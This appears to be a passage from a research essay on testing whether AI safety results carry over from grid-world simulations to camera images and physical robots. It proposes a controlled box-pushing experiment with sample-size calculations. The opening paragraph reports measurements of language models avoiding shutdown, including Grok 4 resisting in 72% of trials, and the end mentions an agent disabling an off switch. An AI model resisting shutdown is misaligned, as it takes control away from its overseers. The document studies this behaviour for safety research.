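Shutdown behaviour would be useful for comparing simulation with hardware, because researchers can give a software agent and a robot the same instruction to stop. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how often language models avoided being shut down. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 avoided shutdown in 0% of trials and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

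These figures show why a physical test would need the same model and wording as the software test. If a robot running GPT-5 complied and a software agent running Grok 4 did not, the difference could come entirely from the model. The researchers would also have to count attempts and successes separately. A language model may be able to edit a file that controls its shutdown, but it can't stop an emergency switch from cutting power to the motors. So a robot could try to avoid shutdown as often as a software agent but succeed less often.

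The number of physical trials also matters. If the true rate of resistance were 50% in both settings, ten robot trials would produce between two and eight cases of resistance about 98% of the time. With only ten trials, a result of 20% on the robot and 50% in software would therefore be weak evidence of a reality gap.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

The main objection to this calibration is that it covers only the conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with reality. Zhan and colleagues accept this objection for their own rates, and Badithela and colleagues' guarantee applies only to scenes drawn from the same population as their paired trials.

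Defenders of calibration can reply that physical testing has the same limit. A robot that passes 1,000 trials in daylight may still be unsafe at night. Random sampling also supports conclusions about untested scenes from the same population. A simulator, in turn, makes it easy to look for changes worth testing physically.

Some evidence suggests that simulators can predict the effect of a new condition. After Li and colleagues saw in simulation that Octo-Base was sensitive to the look of the robot's arm, they wrapped the real arm in gift paper. This hurt Octo-Base's performance more than that of another policy, RT-1-X, as the simulator had predicted. The Gemini team's predictions about new objects and backgrounds also held up. In both cases, though, the researchers had thought of the change in advance, and they measured success at the task. The Gemini team's evidence on harm comes from a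 handful of scenes rebuilt with props.

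## An experiment that would test transfer

Most experiments described so far either changed several things at once or measured how often a robot finished its task instead of how often it did harm. A direct test of transfer would take one safety problem with a known right answer, the box in the corner, and move it from cell codes to camera images in small steps. At each step, researchers would train every safety method from scratch and count how often the box ended up stuck. The rules, R, and R\* would stay the same, so any difference in that count would have to come from the change they had made or from chance.

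### Three things to vary

| What changes | Settings |
|---|---|
| Observation | Cell codes, plain image from above, textured 3D view, real camera |
| Learner | Table, small network, convolutional network, pretrained vision model |
| Layouts in training | 1, 100, a new one every episode |

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, which helps it recognise a box in any position. A pretrained vision model has already learned from a large collection of images.

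Some of the 48 combinations are impossible, because a table can't learn from camera images and a pretrained vision model can't take cell codes as input. A table can use the plain image, since each arrangement of the board has exactly one picture. With the same seed, the agent should behave exactly as it does with cell codes, and any difference means the code has a bug.

A new benchmark usually changes the observation, the learner and the layouts all at once. These invented rates of unsafe episodes show why that is a problem.

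| Observation and layouts | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Cell codes, 1 layout | 5% | 6% |
| Cell codes, 100 layouts | 7% | 8% |
| 3D view, 1 layout | 10% | 12% |
| 3D view, 100 layouts | 40% | 45% |

The 5% and 45% results alone aren't enough to tell what caused the increase. Making each change separately from the 5% starting point accounts for only 8 of the 40 points (5 from the 3D view, 1 from the convolutional network and 2 from the extra layouts). Most of the increase appears only when the agent has both the 3D view and many layouts, perhaps because a network can memorise the images of one room but not of 100. Researchers should therefore test all eight combinations of these three changes, then add the remaining settings one by one.

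### Keeping the task the same

Changing the agent's view can easily change the task too. On the original board, the agent moves in four directions and loses a point with each move. Agents with a first-person view usually turn and walk forward instead. If the agent starts out facing down the board and each quarter turn takes one step, the short route needs two turns and the detour needs six. The short route earns 50 − 7 = 43 points and the detour 50 − 13 = 37, so the agent gains 6 points by jamming the box, instead of 2 on the original board. A 3-point penalty for jamming it would deter the agent on the board but not in the 3D version, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the failure to the change of view. Keeping the four moves and using a camera that follows the agent but never turns avoids the problem.

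A physical robot adds slipping wheels as well as a camera, but researchers could use photographs to test the effect of camera images alone. The outer cells of the 6-by-6 board are all wall, so the agent and the box have at most 16 × 15 = 240 arrangements. Researchers could build the board on a table and photograph each arrangement under 20 lighting conditions, which takes at most 4,800 photographs. After each move, a program would work out the next arrangement from the grid's rules and show the agent a photograph of it. All the photographs in an episode should come from the same lighting conditions, because real glare can last for many steps. Photographing 100 layouts could take 480,000 pictures, so the part of the experiment that uses that many would need a robot or a simulator.

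### Giving the agent the true state

An agent that jams the box may have misjudged where the box was, or it may have seen the box correctly and pushed it anyway. To find out which, researchers can repeat the episodes and give the agent the true state instead of the image.

The substitution is simplest with a network that turns the image into a short list of facts, such as the positions of the agent, the box and the walls, and chooses its move from that list alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested this kind of correction on prediction tasks. In one that used knee X-rays, correcting two facts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. *LICORICE* (2024) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. In three of its environments, the experimenters changed each fact at random 20% of the time, then restored the true values one fact at a time. The agents' reward rose with the number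 of facts corrected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent trained on images jams the box in 40% of episodes when it sees images and in 12% when it gets the true positions. A second agent, trained on the true positions, jams it in 5%. Misread images account for 28 of the 35 extra percentage points. The other 7 come from a worse rule for choosing moves, which the first agent learned while its view was unreliable.

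Giving a model the true facts doesn't always help. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, doing so slightly increased one jointly trained model's error, because the network's internal list didn't match the real facts closely. A similar agent could jam the box more often when given the true positions, even if it had been failing because it misperceived them. Researchers can prevent this by training the part that chooses moves on true facts from the start. They also need to decide which facts to include. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method for picking useful facts did 87% better than the alternatives after correction in a small grid world, but only 0.5% better in the Atari game Boxing.

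The true state can also include things the camera could not have shown, such as a box behind the agent. Researchers should therefore run the substitution twice, once with only the facts visible to the camera and once with the whole board. Any difference between the two runs comes from what the camera could not show. HASARD did a partial version of the first run with its coloured objects.

CRAX can send different inputs to the actor and the critic, so researchers could also run a version in which the critic gets the true state during training while the actor sees only images. If this made the agent safer, poor value estimates would be part of the problem.

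### Reference methods and equal competence

Each setting needs two reference methods with predictable results. The first trains an agent on R alone. This agent should jam the box, as Gallego's models did when they were given only R. If it doesn't jam the box in the 3D view, that setting no longer tests for the fault, and passing there is little evidence that a safety method works. The second method trains an agent on R\*, which researchers can compute in a test world. If even this agent jams the box when it uses a camera, the setting is too hard for the learner, and failing there is only weak evidence against a safety method.

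*IS-Bench* (2025) made a similar check on models that plan household tasks from images. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks, but its safe success rate was only 33.8%. When the experimenters gave the models the correct safety goals for each task, the results suggested that the models' main weakness was in recognising risks on their own, not in following constraints.

Agents also need to be equally good at the task before anyone compares their safety. An agent that stands still for 100 steps scores −100 on both R and R\*, so its safety gap is zero. That looks better than the short route's gap of 10, but the agent's R\* is far below the short route's 35. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that a harmless agent that does nothing can score lower on R\* than an unsafe one that finishes the task, so neither the gap nor R\* is enough by itself.

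In Çağatan and Zhao's box-world scores, most of what looks like a safety difference between Qwen3-235B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini is a difference in ability. Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 22.8 on R\*, 12 points below GPT-5-mini. About 8.9 of those points came from earning less visible reward, and only 3.1 from a larger safety gap.

Low competence can also make an agent look safer. *SENTINEL* (2025) reports that agents using images tended to have higher safety rates than agents using text, but generally completed fewer tasks. It suggests that images help models notice hazards, which may be true, but agents that complete fewer tasks also have fewer chances to cause harm.

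In the box experiment, researchers could compare only agents that reach the goal in at least 95% of episodes and whose success rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. They could save copies of each agent throughout training and compare copies with matching success rates. If an image agent never reaches 95%, they should record its safety as untested.

### Changing what a proxy rule relies on

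On the original board, pushing the box down jams it, but pushing it right does not. An agent could learn which direction is safe without learning anything about corners. Gallego's models wrote such a rule, "entering from the north is dangerous".

Researchers can test for this by reflecting the board across its diagonal, which swaps down with right. The two routes keep their lengths and scores, but now the push to the right jams the box. An agent that pays attention to the walls should be as safe as before, while one that learned directions will jam it.

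With images, the researchers should vary some incidental features of the training layouts, such as the colour of the box, the floor texture near the corner or the direction of the light, and keep others constant. They will then know which proxies were available to the agent. They can change the constant features one at a time and report those results separately from results on familiar boards.

### Measures and sample sizes

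The experiment needs to measure the safety gap, the rate of unsafe episodes, and rank agreement. The safety gap works here because R and R\* are on the same scale in the box world, but it mixes two kinds of harm. An average gap of 4 could mean that the box ended up in a corner in 40% of episodes or against a wall in 80%. Splitting the rate of unsafe episodes by where the box got stuck distinguishes these cases. Rank agreement measures verdict transfer as the share of pairs of methods that come out in the same order in two settings. Five methods make ten pairs, and a random order would match on all ten with probability 1/120. Pairs whose difference could easily be due to chance should not count.

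The number of training runs matters as much as the number of test episodes. CRAX (Tomilin et al.) measured how the 95% confidence interval of a final score narrowed as seeds were added. The table applies those percentages to an unsafe rate of 20%. It is only a rough guide, because the percentages are averages over rewards and costs on eight robot tasks.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean | Interval around an unsafe rate of 20% |
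|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 90% | 2% to 38% |
| 3 | 40% | 12% to 28% |
| 5 | 22% | 16% to 24% |

With three seeds, an experiment could easily fail to distinguish a method with a 20% unsafe rate from one with a 30% rate. Three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% of the mean after 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy. Ten seeds per condition is a reasonable start, with more wherever training sometimes fails.

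The number of episodes needed depends on how rare the failure is. If each episode is unsafe with probability p, the chance of n safe episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so an agent with no failures in n independent episodes has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. Çağatan and Zhao ran 100 episodes for each model in each world, so a perfect record would only have shown a failure rate below about 3%. Lyu and colleagues used 50 episodes over three seeds for each combination of model, task and setting, which gives a bound of about 6%.

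The trials have to be independent. If the board, the agent and the starting position never vary, 3,000 episodes are one episode repeated 3,000 times. If ten agents complete 3,000 episodes without a failure, that shows those ten agents are safe, but the next training run could still produce an unsafe one. At 95% confidence, ten safe agents out of ten are consistent with up to about 26% of training runs producing unsafe agents. Getting that figure below 5% takes 59 safe agents in a row.

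Ranking the methods takes much less testing. About 300 independent episodes per method give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between unsafe rates of 20% and 30%.

### What each view predicts

The holders of the three views have not published predictions for this experiment, so the table infers them from their general arguments.

| Change | View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
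|---|---|---|---|
| Table to network | Minimal check | Methods that jam the box with a table also do so with a network | Several of those methods become safe |
| Table to network | Complexity | Little changes, because the board is still small | Unsafe rates rise as much as they do in the 3D view |
| Table to network | Engineering | Agreement has to be measured for each method | One agreement rate fits every method |
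| Cell codes to images | Minimal check | Methods that failed with cell codes still fail | Several of them are safe at equal task success |
| Cell codes to images | Complexity | Methods that passed with cell codes start to fail | Nearly all of them still pass |
| Cell codes to images | Engineering | Agreement in one kind of light may not hold in another | Agreement is the same in light that nobody had tested |
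| Image to true state | Minimal check | Most of the extra unsafe episodes disappear | Most of them remain |
| Image to true state | Complexity | Many remain, because the agent learned to see and act together | Nearly all of them disappear |
| Image to true state | Engineering | The share that disappears depends on the camera | The share is the same for every camera |
| One layout to many | Minimal check | An agent trained on R alone still jams the box | It learns to take the detour |
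| One layout to many | Complexity | Methods that passed on one layout fail on unfamiliar ones | They pass on those too |
| One layout to many | Engineering | A pass covers only layouts like those tested | The pass rate holds for very different layouts |

The minimal-check and complexity views could both be right about images, since methods that failed in grid worlds could keep failing while some that passed start to fail. The views conflict more directly over the true-state substitution, which would show how far perception and safe behavior are separate problems.

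The engineering predictions are easy to satisfy because they mostly require only that results vary. A stricter test would measure agreement on half of the methods, use it to predict agreement on the other half, and treat a large prediction error as evidence against the approach.

### Tools and partial attempts

Minigrid and Miniworld, two free code libraries, come closest to a ready-made tool. Minigrid provides two-dimensional grid worlds, and Miniworld provides three-dimensional rooms that the agent sees through first-person images of 80 by 60 pixels. Researchers can control both with nearly the same code. In *Minigrid & Miniworld*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) built matching tasks in the two libraries, where an agent had to go to an object named in an instruction. The whole comparison took 101 to 138 lines of code.

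A PPO agent first trained in the grid. Parts of its network were then copied into a new agent, which trained in the 3D world for 200,000 steps. Copying only the critic improved learning by about 4% compared with starting from scratch. Copying the actor, the critic and the part that reads instructions, and then freezing all three, made learning 31% worse. People didn't clearly benefit from practising in the grid either. Five people who practised there first averaged a reward of 0.87 in a 3D maze, while five who started in the maze averaged 0.90. These results cover only reward, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

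Researchers would have to change both libraries before running the box experiment. The standard actions include picking things up but not pushing them, and an agent that could pick up the box could lift it out of the corner. Both libraries normally reward the agent only for finishing, so researchers would also have to add a penalty for each step. Miniworld's agent moves by turning and walking, which changes the value of the two routes.

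Studies that use both Minigrid and Miniworld often change other things between them. *ASPECT* (2026) gives its Miniworld agent, but not its Minigrid agent, extra reward for getting closer to the goal. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) uses both libraries and Sokoban, and a quarter turn takes three actions in the smaller of its 3D worlds and six in the larger. These choices suit research on carrying skills from task to task, but in the box experiment each would be another possible explanation for a change in safety.

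Other studies have each run part of this design on safety. Krakovna and colleagues replaced exact values with a neural network on the same boards. CRAX changed the observation and the kind of network together. Lyu and colleagues varied the image separately from the scene, but only after training, so they tested whether a policy transfers rather than whether a method does. Their visual changes also accumulate, so images from a new viewpoint have altered lighting and surfaces too. Searches up to October 2026 found no study that combined these parts on a safety property, but the searches were limited and could have missed one.

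Çağatan and Zhao's version of the 2017 suite would be an easy place to start. It can present the same board as numbers, text or a colour image, but they tested only the text. Testing one vision-language model on each format would change only the observation, though the image is too simple to test vision thoroughly.

### Costs and limits

Testing five methods on eight combinations, with ten seeds each, would take 400 training runs. One 500-million-step PPO run on a simple CRAX task took 13 minutes on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, with measurements as input. At that speed, the 400 runs would take about 87 hours. If using images instead made each run take ten times as long, they would take 36 days on one chip, or about four days on nine.

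Physical trials take longer. If each one takes two minutes, including putting the box back, 300 trials of each of five methods take 50 hours. Showing that a single method fails less than 0.1% of the time would take 100 hours, and one failure would mean starting again with a larger sample.

Testing five methods can show whether a ranking holds, but five is far too few to estimate what share of unsafe methods pass in the grid world.

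A result about the box might not hold for other safety problems either. In the 2019 tests, model-free AUP kept the box out of the corner but disabled the off switch. The box board also has no people on it, nothing there moves unless the agent pushes it, and any damage is visible at once. To learn about shutdown or delayed harm, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a board built for each.
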